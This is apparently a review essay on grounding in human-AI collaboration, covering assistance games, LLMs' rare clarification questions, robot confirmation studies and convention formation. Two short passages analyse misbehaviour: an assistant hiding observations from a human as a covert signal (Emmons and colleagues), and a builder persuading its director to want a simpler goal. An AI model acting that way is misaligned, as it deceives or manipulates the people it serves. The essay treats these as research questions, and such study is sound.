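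GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time. Its internal probabilities for the pieces it chose averaged 97%, which was far too high. When the researchers asked it to state its beliefs, its confidence averaged 55%, close to its actual accuracy. Its stated confidence also helped somewhat to distinguish right placements from wrong ones. Given one of each, its confidence was higher for the right one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

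It rarely told its partner any of this. The researchers also replayed the recorded instructions to two newer models and counted how often each model asked for clarification:

| Model | Asks when it sees pictures of the pieces | Asks when it reads descriptions of them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

The newest of the three asked fewer questions than its predecessor, so models don't simply ask more as they improve. When GPT-5.5 placed a piece from pictures, it chose the wrong one about a third of the time. When GPT-5 saw pictures, it asked questions twice as often on turns where the original builder had gone wrong (22%) as on turns where the builder had been right (11%). All three models are behind the current best and were responding to single replayed turns, so newer models could behave quite differently with a live partner.

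This is probably far from optimal under the value-of-information rule. A builder who is 55% confident should ask a question that would resolve the uncertainty, unless asking is more than 45% as bad as placing a wrong piece. Here one wrong piece ruins the whole puzzle and the director can't see it, so asking would usually be worthwhile. REVOIR makes this comparison explicitly, whereas an ordinary chat model has no step that requires it.

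A low rate of questions isn't necessarily a problem. The human builders in the Minecraft dialogues asked roughly one clarification question for every 12 messages from the director, or 8%. Not every message was an instruction, so the rate per instruction must have been higher, but still not very high. Those builders could ask few questions because the director was watching them build. The language models asked about as rarely, even though nobody could see what they had done. Poelitz and colleagues cite analyses by Omar Shaikh and colleagues from 2024 and 2025, which found that language models ask for clarification less often than people do and generally lack initiative in grounding.

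The models also missed the uncertainty that look-alike pieces create. When Poelitz and colleagues made instructions vaguer, both errors and the models' expressed uncertainty rose. When they instead filled the board with pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% but expressed uncertainty hardly changed. The model tended to settle on one look-alike almost as confidently as it would have chosen the right piece. Telling the builder to ask when it is unsure can't help in such cases. Human Minecraft builders had a somewhat similar blind spot for ambiguous words, though it rarely did harm.

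### What the director can tell from the reply

The researchers then took the director's side. They showed 210 people recorded turns in which a human director gave an instruction and GPT-4.1 replied that it had carried it out. Participants judged whether the piece was right and chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask about it or give a better instruction. Only 36% of the placements in this set were right. Each participant saw one of five versions:

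| What the participant had to go on | Accepted right pieces | Accepted wrong pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original reply | 79% | 78% |
| The reply plus an exact description of the piece placed | 79% | 57% |
| The same, plus an expression of doubt on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The same, plus an expression of doubt whenever the model's stated beliefs were spread widely | 60% | 50% |
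| The original reply and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original replies, people couldn't tell at all whether the model had picked the right piece. The model often repeated the director's words, so it answered "the pink piece" with "the pink piece" whichever pink piece it had picked. As Traum pointed out, a repetition shows only that the words were received. A description of the piece actually chosen gives the director something to check, as a Lego builder did by holding up a block. With these descriptions, people accepted wrong pieces less often, by 21 percentage points, and didn't reject more of the right ones.

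The third version did almost as well as showing people the board, but no real assistant could produce it, because the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to add the doubts. A real assistant could use the fourth version, but it did no better than the plain description. People became suspicious of the wrong placements that the model flagged, but also of right ones.

A model's own doubts may still be useful. On the turns used in the study, the model's stated beliefs happened to give no information about which placements were wrong, although they gave some across the full set. Of the placements it flagged, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all those shown. The participants responded sensibly to a nearly random warning. A more accurate warning might well come closer to the third version.

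Participants also judged turns from someone else's conversation, and their choices had no effect on what happened next. A director in a live session could have tested the model with a follow-up question, though in the original sessions directors who couldn't see the board seldom did.

### A robot that checks first

People don't always welcome more confirmation. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026), 32 people worked across a table from Tiago, a robot with a head and an arm. In one task they stocked the shelves of a pretend grocery shop, and in the other they prepared a pretend injection for a critically ill patient while a timer counted down. Tiago fetched objects the participants couldn't reach.

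The researchers controlled how Tiago responded. For half of the participants, it stated its interpretation of what they wanted and waited for confirmation. For the other half, it acted without asking. In each half, the researchers had it interpret some participants correctly and misinterpret others in plausible ways, for instance by answering "Can you pass me that?" as a question about its abilities. A second robot gave Tiago a few scripted hints of the kind people often use instead of direct orders, so that every participant saw how Tiago handled them.

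People's sense that they and Tiago understood each other depended mainly on whether it got things right. Whether it confirmed made no reliable difference. Participants reported putting in more effort themselves when Tiago misunderstood them and when it confirmed, though confirming added slightly less effort in the medical task. Zhang and colleagues report the same standard error, 0.002, for four influences on effort. That is implausibly precise for 32 people and may mean that the statistical model didn't fit properly, so the interviews are a better guide here than the coefficients.

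In the interviews, people whose robot checked every step in the grocery task found the checks tiresome. One "just wanted to press a skip button". In the medical task, people appreciated the same checks, and some whose robot had acted without asking said it should have asked. One participant whose robot kept making unannounced mistakes devised their own check. They asked Tiago whether it knew where the powder was, and requested the 30 grams only after it had named the white box.

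Zhang and colleagues conclude that partners should sometimes balance effort instead of minimizing it, and present this as an extension of the principle of least collaborative effort. It seems closer to an application of the original principle, because a patient's injection requires a higher grounding criterion than a shelf of groceries and so justifies more work. The decision-theoretic threshold also justifies more work for the injection.

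The study's evidence about confirmation is limited in two ways. The version of Tiago that confirmed also described objects more precisely than the version that simply acted, so people may have been reacting to either difference. Several participants also said the medical task didn't feel dangerous because they knew it was a simulation.

### When every partner knows the goal

In all of these tasks, the assistant had to learn what its partner wanted. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) removes that problem. In its Minecraft benchmark, MineCollab, language models work together to cook, craft objects or build from a blueprint. In the building tasks, the agents know the blueprint, but each has only some of the materials and tools. One might have the stone for the base while another has the wood for the roof.

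The agents still did badly. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.36 out of 1 for how closely the finished building matched the blueprint, and GPT-4o scored 0.31. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current agents can build. Agents often undid each other's work, for example by tearing out a layer of stone that a partner had just laid. In the cooking and crafting tasks, success fell from as much as 90% with two agents to less than 30% with five, as they duplicated work and competed for the same ingredients and furnace.

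An assistance game with a known θ would be trivial by comparison, because its solution specifies what both players do in every situation. These agents had no such solution, so they had to agree on who would do what. Ann and Burton settled this part of joint action mostly without words when they assembled their television stand.

White and colleagues also ran versions of the cooking and crafting tasks in which only one agent had the recipe for something another had to make, so it had to pass on the steps. Performance fell by as much as 15%, which they take as evidence that communication is the main bottleneck. But the agents' instructions may have contributed to the drop, because the standard prompt told them to be brief and not to "give instructions or make lists unless asked". The cooking prompt also told them to communicate their plans clearly, which conflicted with that advice.

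### Who does the repairing

When a machine acts on a wrong guess without comment, the person alone has to notice the mistake and fix it. This happened to the participants whose version of Tiago misunderstood them and said nothing. They described watching its movements for signs of whether it had understood and planning their sentences to avoid the next mistake, and one reported having to "think the way Tiago thinks".

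AssistanceZero shares the work of repair better, although it can't use language. The person still has to notice the mistake but needs to fix only one block. AssistanceZero then uses that correction as evidence about the plan and revises its predictions for the whole house. GPT-4.1 carried out the correction as one more instruction, and when it lost track of a rotated piece, the person had to make the whole repair again.

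Some designs hide repairs from the user. In *Talking-to-Build*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people build in Minecraft either by typing exact commands or by telling GPT-4-turbo, another older model, what they wanted. If the model produced an invalid command, the system changed its own prompt and tried again, up to five times, without involving the player. Participants enjoyed the game more with the model, rating the experience 3.4 out of 4, compared with 3.0 when they typed commands. But the retries dealt only with commands that Minecraft couldn't execute. If the model had produced a valid command for the wrong kind of house, the system would have run it and left the player to notice the mistake.

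People may also be less willing to work at mutual understanding with a machine. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, who found that people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI. They were more willing to do so when the partner was made more human-like. The finding predates today's chatbots, and people who use them every day may behave differently. If it still holds, it could help explain why directors in the puzzle study made so few repairs when they couldn't see the board. A person had to suspect an error before anyone could fix it, and the machine's replies gave little reason to suspect one.

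The difference in medium complicates every comparison between these studies and the ones with human pairs. The Lego partners spoke aloud, and the director could watch the builder's hands and interrupt mid-movement. The puzzle partners typed, and the director saw at most a still picture after the builder had finished a move and sent a message, so the builder couldn't hold a piece in the air and wait for a "yes". Some of the missing grounding is probably due to the medium, and some to what people expect of machines.

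Poelitz and colleagues adapted their puzzle from a 2013 study by Darren Gergle and colleagues, in which human pairs communicated more when they lost the shared view. The machine partner therefore probably caused part of the difference, but the two studies used different interfaces and ran more than a decade apart. Laidlaw and colleagues had a human expert take the assistant's place in their game, which is the right kind of control, but the game had no messages. A cleaner test would give human and machine builders the same chat window and the same view of the blocks, and separately vary whether the director believes the builder is a person or a machine.

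## Which parts of grounding does the model leave out, and can they be added?

A shared chat window helps people and machines only if they can interpret each other's messages. The standard assistance game assumes they can, along with several other things that partners normally have to establish for themselves. Researchers can model how partners establish some of these things, usually by making the game larger.

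### A code that nobody agreed on

Suppose the house needs only a roof, and the director is equally likely to want a gable roof or a flat one. The right roof earns 1 point and the wrong one earns nothing. The director can't speak, but can tap the table or clap. Neither signal takes away points or directly changes the house.

Two codes would work equally well: tap for gable and clap for flat, or the reverse. Let *q* be the probability that both partners use the same one. A builder who acts on the signal earns *q* on average. If the builder can check at a cost of *c*, and the check always settles the matter, checking earns 1 − *c*. So checking pays when

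*q* < 1 − *c*.

When nothing favours either code, *q* is 0.5, and a check that takes 0.2 off the payoff raises the average payoff from 0.5 to 0.8. In the standard solution, the partners coordinate before the director sees the plan, so *q* is 1 and a check would only lower the payoff.

But checking also requires signals with a shared meaning. Say the builder holds up a gable and the director taps or claps in reply. If the builder reads the reply correctly with probability *r*, the payoff with checking is only *r* − *c*. When the signals for "yes" and "no" are as arbitrary as the signals for the roofs, *r* equals *q*, so checking just lowers the payoff by *c*.

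Partners can escape this by using something whose meaning doesn't depend on a code. For example, the builder can put up the gable and see whether the director takes it down. If the director does, both learn that their codes differ, but if both then switch codes, their codes will still differ.

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting partners who trained separately to succeed at their first attempt. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two strangers who each choose one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they choose the same one. With nothing to tell the levers apart, they succeed a tenth of the time. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, both should choose it, because it is the only one that stands out. Agents that train together settle on one of the better levers and then fail with strangers. Other-play prevents this by training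 each agent with a copy of itself that sees the levers under shuffled labels.

Other-play doesn't help with the roof, because tapping and clapping are interchangeable. It also moves the agreement to an earlier stage, since Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule independent designers should agree on. Their method requires the designers to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

Differences in effort can single out a code. Suppose 70% of directors want a gable, and a clap takes two units of effort and a tap one. Using the tap for the gable takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 units on average, and the reverse takes 1.7, so each partner can work out alone which code takes less effort. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, use this principle in a game where a robot signals by moving across a grid and a camera has to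 guess its message. It works only if both partners know how much effort each signal takes and how common each message is, and two moves that take the same effort are still ambiguous.

Partners can also settle an arbitrary choice by watching each other. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, had two agents try to pick the same card out of five. Other-play agents did no better than chance. Agents that could see which card their partner was attending to, and had learned to direct their own attention to the cards, matched 82% of the time with partners from separate training runs. This success partly shows that the agents needed a way to see each other's attention, but agents that had this without the training to attend to cards also stayed at chance.

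This resembles Clark and Marshall's co-presence, but the agents had an easier task than people do because each received an exact map of its partner's attention. The method was tested in a cooking game played only by artificial agents, where only one partner knew the recipe and the two often couldn't see the same things. It scored 132 points, against 117 for other-play alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

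### Learning a code together

Partners who play repeatedly can learn a code from their mistakes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves how well this can work in a repeated assistance game. In each round, the human sees a goal and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward.

The solution also addresses the problem of both partners switching policies at once by having the human switch rarely while the assistant adapts quickly. The human's algorithm works out a good pair of policies from the goals so far and plays the human's half, and the assistant learns to respond to it.

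Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure regret, which is how far the pair's total reward falls short of about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They use 63% because no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture about computation is false. Over *T* rounds, regret grows roughly as *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as *T*<sup>−1/4</sup>, and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The players can learn without prior agreement, but they learn faster if they begin with a shared table that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies. Halving the average shortfall then takes only four times as many rounds.

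However, the proof relies on strong assumptions about both players. It assumes that the human follows an algorithm that real people don't follow, and that the assistant sees the reward after each round. In the standard game the assistant can't see the reward, because people's satisfaction isn't available as a number.

People learn names faster than this because they don't start from arbitrary signals. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, model a speaker who is unsure what words mean to a particular listener, learns from each exchange, and gradually carries the lessons over to other listeners. The speaker weighs clarity against effort and tends to choose the utterance with the highest score:

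(1 − *w*) × ln P(the listener picks the right object) − *w* × length.

Suppose *w* is 0.1 and length is the number of words. The director thinks "the skater" would work with a new builder 30% of the time, and a ten-word description 90% of the time. The name scores 0.9 × ln 0.3 − 0.2 = −1.28 and the description scores −1.09, so the director describes the figure. Once the name is as reliable as the description, it scores −0.29, so the director uses it instead. With a stranger, the director is unsure again and goes back to describing, as directors did in the tangram experiments. But if a name works with one partner after another, the director comes to expect the next person to know it too.

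Maeda and colleagues built a model of this kind for their Lego towers. Their simulated partners already share words for blocks and positions, but not for five larger shapes. The partners start by treating all 5! = 120 ways of matching five names to the five shapes as equally likely. The director describes a tower block by block, and may propose a name once the builder has worked out the whole. Both then use Bayes' rule to favour the pairings that fit. Instructions shrink from six steps to two. However, the model assumes that the partners have reached consensus before they update, and people use grounding to establish that consensus.

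In Thomas, Silvi and colleagues' *PACE* (2024), the director also invents the abstractions. It looks for combinations of blocks that recur in its instructions, names one of them with a new term, and learns from the builder's success whether to keep the term. Instructions shortened from about ten steps to five on average. A version that always chose the shortest instruction introduced terms faster than the builder could learn them, and eventually the pair stopped recovering from the confusion. But a single training process adjusts both partners' neural networks to reduce their joint error, and a person and a machine can't coordinate that way in conversation.

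The first gap is therefore more in the standard solution than in the idea of an assistance game. Partners in such a game can build conventions as they play, as long as they start with something they can both recognize, such as the effort an action takes, a visible mistake or a few words.

### Understanding that the director can't see

A director in the standard game can calculate what the builder believes, so the director learns nothing from a nod. A nod can be informative if the builder knows even one fact that the director doesn't.

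Suppose there is an 80% chance that the builder heard which side the door goes on. Putting it on the wrong side loses 10 points, and repeating the instruction costs 1 but always works. Going straight on would lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, so the director should repeat it. Now suppose that a builder who heard correctly nods, at a cost of 0.1, and that one who didn't stays still. The director repeats the instruction only when there is no nod, and the average cost falls to

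0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

The nod adds nothing to the house, but it saves the pair 0.72 points.

A nod is useful only if builders know when they have misheard. If half of those who misheard nod anyway, one nod in nine comes from a builder who has the wrong side in mind. Going on after a nod then loses 1.1 on average, so the director should repeat the instruction every time, which makes the nod useless again. A reply like "So it goes on the left" would still help, because it shows what the builder heard.

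The problem stays manageable when each partner has a single private fact, because it becomes larger but doesn't keep growing as the partners build. The imaginary coordinator that turns the standard game into a one-agent problem gives the director a rule that depends on the plan, and it can also give the builder a rule that depends on what the builder heard. With 1,000 arrangements of blocks, 20 plans and three things the builder might have heard, there are 60,000 hidden states instead of 20,000. If the builder has five possible actions, the coordinator chooses from 5<sup>3</sup> = 125 possible rules for the builder instead of five actions.

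It does grow if the builder might mishear each instruction. The number of possible records of what the builder heard then doubles with each instruction, as it did when only the builder could feel whether a block was loose.

People may keep this problem small by grounding as they go. When a builder lays a block right after each instruction, the director can see what the builder understood, and neither has to keep wondering about it. The records accumulate only while the director can't see what the builder understood.

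*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies the general case, in which each player makes private observations throughout the game. It adds a set of possible observations for each player and a rule for how likely each observation is. The result is a full Dec-POMDP, so no method can efficiently find an optimal pair of policies in general. There may also be several optimal pairs, because the players could communicate in different ways, which brings back the problem of the code.

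Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal assistant with private information must sometimes hide something from the human to send a message, even though the two share a goal and the assistant could have achieved the same physical result without hiding anything. For example, a builder who knows that a block is cracked might cover one corner of the table to indicate which block is cracked. This works if the director knows the code, but most people would assume that the builder's hand was in the way, just as someone who reads 37 degrees on a thermometer takes it to be the temperature and not a message.

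The assistant always has an optimal policy that, taken as a whole, doesn't interfere, but that policy may still include individual acts of hiding. In a related case, the assistant has an incentive to hide something to find out what the human prefers, and this incentive disappears if the human can state the preference. That is a good argument for giving assistants a language, which most current ones have.

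So a game can represent hidden understanding, and we can then calculate the value of a check, but the game is hard to solve. Emmons and colleagues also show that the human can form well-calibrated beliefs about the world if the human knows the assistant's policy, or at least has accurate odds for which policy it follows, but few people know either about the assistants they use.

### Goals that change or don't exist yet

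The standard game leaves out a director who moves the door after seeing it in place. Stuart Russell's suggestion that people may be unsure of their own preferences covers part of this case. The model can keep θ fixed but let the director see only hints of it. Suppose the director thinks the door belongs in the middle with probability 0.6 and on the left with probability 0.4, and will know for certain on seeing it. The right door is worth 10 points. Asking where it goes is useless, because the director can only answer "probably the middle", and building it there scores 6 on average. A quick mock-up takes 2 points off the score but lets the builder get the door right, which gives 10 − 2 = 8. An optimal builder would therefore make a mock-up and watch the director's reaction, as architects do with scale models.

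With this extension, the director learns something private from every arrangement of blocks, so private observations accumulate again unless the director keeps saying what they have learned. The assistant also needs a model of how people discover what they want, and if that model is wrong, the assistant could treat a discovery as a mistake.

A goal that really changes is harder to model. The goals in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' game may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. They prove that learning faces basic limits if someone can choose each new goal in response to earlier rounds. The door moves to the left because of what the builder did, so that change is a response to an earlier round. But the proof allows for the worst possible sequence of goals, and an ordinary director isn't trying to make the builder fail.

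The designer must also choose which goal counts. If the builder earns points for satisfying whatever the director wants at the end, it can gain by persuading the director to want a simpler house. If it earns points only for the original goal, it should leave the door in the middle even when the director now asks for it on the left. The mathematics allows either rule, or a mixture of the two, but doesn't determine which to use.

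The formalism can describe a director who discovers a goal and, with further assumptions, one who changes it, but not two partners who start with a box of blocks and no plan and decide together what to build. θ could stand for the house they would eventually agree on, but then every proposal would be a guess about an existing fact, which Ann and Burton's proposals weren't. The partners could instead have separate preferences and bargain, but then the builder would have interests of its own, and the game would no longer be one of assistance.

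### A plan that isn't on the list

If the builder's list of possible plans leaves out the one the director has in mind, updating by Bayes' rule can make the builder confident in the wrong plan.

Suppose the director wants a round house, but the builder considers only a square one and an L-shaped one, and thinks them equally likely. The director lays five curved blocks in an arc. Each move would have a probability of only 2% if the house were square and 1% if it were L-shaped, so each one doubles the odds in favour of the square house. After five moves the odds are 32 to 1, and the builder is 97% sure that the director wants a square house.

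The failure in Lazarski and Fisac's block game, where the robot builds the tall shape whatever the human does, is different because the right goal was on that robot's list. Better reasoning about the human's move could prevent this failure.

The builder can notice that something is wrong by asking how well its best explanation predicts what it has seen. One way to do this is to add "something else" to the list. Give it a starting probability of 1%, share the rest equally between the other two plans, and let "something else" predict each of ten possible moves 10% of the time. After the five curved blocks its probability is

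(0.01 × 0.1<sup>5</sup>) / (0.01 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> + 0.495 × 0.02<sup>5</sup> + 0.495 × 0.01<sup>5</sup>) ≈ 0.98.

If the director had instead made five moves that a square house predicts 30% of the time, it would have fallen below 0.01%.

The builder can tell from this that it hasn't understood, but not what to build. It could stop, as Lazarski and Fisac expect a robot to do when a human's action fits none of its hypotheses. It could also ask an open question such as "What are we building?", much as people say "huh?" A language model could suggest further candidates, as one does in REVOIR, but these may also leave out the right plan.

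A clumsy director also makes surprising moves, so a builder with the right list of plans but the wrong model of the director may take a slip as evidence that the director's plan is missing from the list.

Some misunderstandings produce no surprise. The chief engineer took "ones" to mean the shelters, which fitted the words perfectly, and only the press officer could tell that this was wrong. An assistant that tests only its own predictions would have missed the error. Adding "something else" to the list fills part of the gap, but to catch errors like the engineer's, the assistant has to show its understanding to someone who can recognize the mistake.

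### Relying on a partner

When the builder says "I'll do the left wall", the director can start on something else. On Gilbert's account, the director is also entitled to complain if the builder never builds it. The standard game doesn't include promises, and they seem unnecessary at first, because a builder with no interests of its own has no reason to let the director down.

The builder may still have a reason to change its mind. Suppose the director has prepared a beam to rest on the left wall, and that work will lose 4 points if the wall isn't there. The builder now sees another task that would earn 1 point more. If it knows about the beam, it will build the wall, because the loss counts against its own reward. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that the director has prepared anything, the expected loss is 0.8 points, so it will switch. A builder that wants the best for the director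 can therefore still leave them with a useless beam.

An optimal pair could avoid this by following the rule "do what you said, or give notice first", whenever that yields more reward on average than deciding afresh each time. The same reasoning would justify Cohen and Levesque's duty to tell the team when a goal is finished or hopeless. Shared reward can replace much of what commitment does, if both partners know the rule.

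Maximizing reward can't replace a speaker's entitlement to an answer. *Pursuing and Demonstrating Understanding in Dialogue*, DeVault and Stone's review of computer models of conversation, describes David Traum and James Allen's view that speakers are obliged to show their understanding and address the issues others raise, in addition to pursuing the practical interests they share. An assistant that only maximizes reward would ignore a question if answering took more effort than it saved, but someone who asks "Why did you put the door there?" usually expects an answer even then.

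One could subtract reward for unanswered questions, but that would make the obligation to answer one more preference, which a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh. Bratman would say that little is lost by leaving obligation out, since on his view people can act together without owing each other anything. That may be right for two partners whose interests are identical. But a person who uses an assistant can't inspect its reward, and people want commitments partly so that they can rely on partners whose motives they can't check. A game that assumes a shared reward removes that reason for commitment.

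### Models built for grounding

Researchers who build dialogue systems have modelled grounding directly, without first defining a shared reward. Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* describes a model in which each utterance performs one or more of seven grounding acts. A speaker can initiate a unit of content, continue it, repair it or cancel it, and either partner can acknowledge it, request an acknowledgement or request a repair. After each act, the program looks up what the unit still needs:

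| What happens at the table | Grounding act | What the instruction still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The director says where the long block goes | Initiate | The builder's acknowledgement |
| The builder asks which long block | Request repair | A repair by the director, then an acknowledgement |
| The director adds that it is the red one | Repair | The builder's acknowledgement |
| The builder says "okay" | Acknowledge | Nothing |

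A program can therefore follow the state of a conversation as it happens. In Clark and Schaefer's account, you often can't tell whether a presentation is finished until you see what happens next. If one person says "Move the boxcar to Corning" and then "and load it with oranges", the first sentence was a complete presentation only if the partner said "okay" in between. Traum's program records the same thing after the first sentence, whichever happens next. It can also reopen a unit if a misunderstanding comes to light later, so "grounded" means only that, by the program's best estimate, both people have understood.

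To stay simple, the program treats content as either grounded or not. It doesn't represent how sure the partners are, or whether another check is worth the trouble. Paek and Horvitz's Receptionist used probabilities and utilities to decide whether to ask, but kept no comparable record of what each partner had acknowledged. The two approaches would combine naturally. A combined program could use the record to find which checks are open, then use the probabilities and utilities to decide which of them are worth making.

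DeVault and Stone doubt that such a combination would be enough. A POMDP must specify in advance what each utterance can contribute and what evidence it gives, but people keep inventing utterances for new situations. DeVault and Stone instead treat grounding as problem solving. Their system, COREF, keeps track of several possible interpretations of what the partners have said and constructs replies that make sense under that uncertainty.

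An assistant's partners may also understand a message and still not respond as intended. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026) study an assistant that interrupts a group to make it reconsider, though the group may resist or reinterpret its suggestions. They prove that some common training methods produce an optimal assistant only if the group adopts its suggestions unchanged. They also ran simulations in which copies of GPT-4o played all the group members and always altered the suggestions. An assistant trained for such interruptions left the group with the most common ground in only one of the two tasks.

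### Where does the common ground come from?

*Common Ground in Cooperative Communication* (Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto, 2023) describes a teacher who has an idea to convey and a learner who has to infer it from a signal. Each has a communication plan, which gives the probability of every combination of signal and idea. Earlier mathematical models of communication, including Fisac and colleagues' account of teaching a robot, gave both partners full knowledge of each other's assumptions. Hao and colleagues prove that this reduces the problem to one agent communicating with itself.

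In their own model, common ground is a pair of sets: the plans that the teacher considers and the plans that the learner considers. The smaller the sets, the more the partners are assuming about each other. If the sets overlap, both can choose the same plan. If they don't, the partners can only try to choose plans that are close together, and the model measures their disagreement by

Σ *P*<sub>T</sub>(*d*, *h*) × ln [*P*<sub>T</sub>(*d*, *h*) / *P*<sub>L</sub>(*d*, *h*)],

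where *d* is a signal, *h* an idea, and *P*<sub>T</sub> and *P*<sub>L</sub> the two plans. Say a director taps for 90% of gables and claps for 90% of flat roofs, while the builder expects only 60% in each case. The disagreement is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. It would be zero if they had the same plan.

The director and builder can agree perfectly even when the signals mean nothing, for example if the director taps and claps at random and the builder knows it. The full model therefore has another term, which can reward or penalize plans that tie signals to ideas. At some settings, the partners do best by conveying nothing.

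This improves on models in which partners know everything about each other, but it takes the two sets as given. Hao and colleagues call the question of how partners arrive at them an "independent and antecedent problem". The richer assistance games have the same difficulty. If the players don't know each other's code, the designer adds a probability for each code, and both players know those probabilities. If the players might start with different probabilities, the designer adds a probability for that too. Each addition lets the partners learn something they previously took for granted, but it also relies on a new assumption.

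People also start with some common ground. The tangram partners shared English and were ready to see a skater in seven black shapes. A model can therefore fairly assume some common ground, but it matters whether the model derives something that wasn't there at the start. Hawkins and colleagues' model does, because it begins with general uncertainty about words and arrives at names specific to one pair. An optimal pair of policies for a partially observable game doesn't, because the players have settled the meaning of every signal before the first move.

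Whether people and machines share enough to begin with is an empirical question. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), Jones, Lombardi and colleagues had pairs describe the same ten tangrams to each other five times, swapping roles as they went:

| Pair | Correct choices, first to last round | Words per description, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
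| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end |

Human pairs and AI pairs both developed reliable descriptions. People mostly compared the figures to things like an ice skater, while GPT-5 relied much more on geometry. In mixed pairs, GPT-5 also did not stick more closely to descriptions that had worked for the human.

Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its messages short and shorten them further as it went on. Its messages now resembled a person's, and it reused successful descriptions more. The mixed pairs became slightly more accurate but still did much worse than two people. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners also need similar ways of interpreting what they hear and see. GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the gap between mixed pairs and human pairs may have changed.

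Training can help models form conventions with people. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Jones et al., 2025) reports that image-and-text models trained on both success and message length formed conventions with human listeners, although the model always gave the descriptions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports better convention formation after training on ordinary human conversations, even though the training didn't include the game used in the test. The conversations taught the models something about how people shorten what they say, so the models already had some common ground with people before they met a partner.
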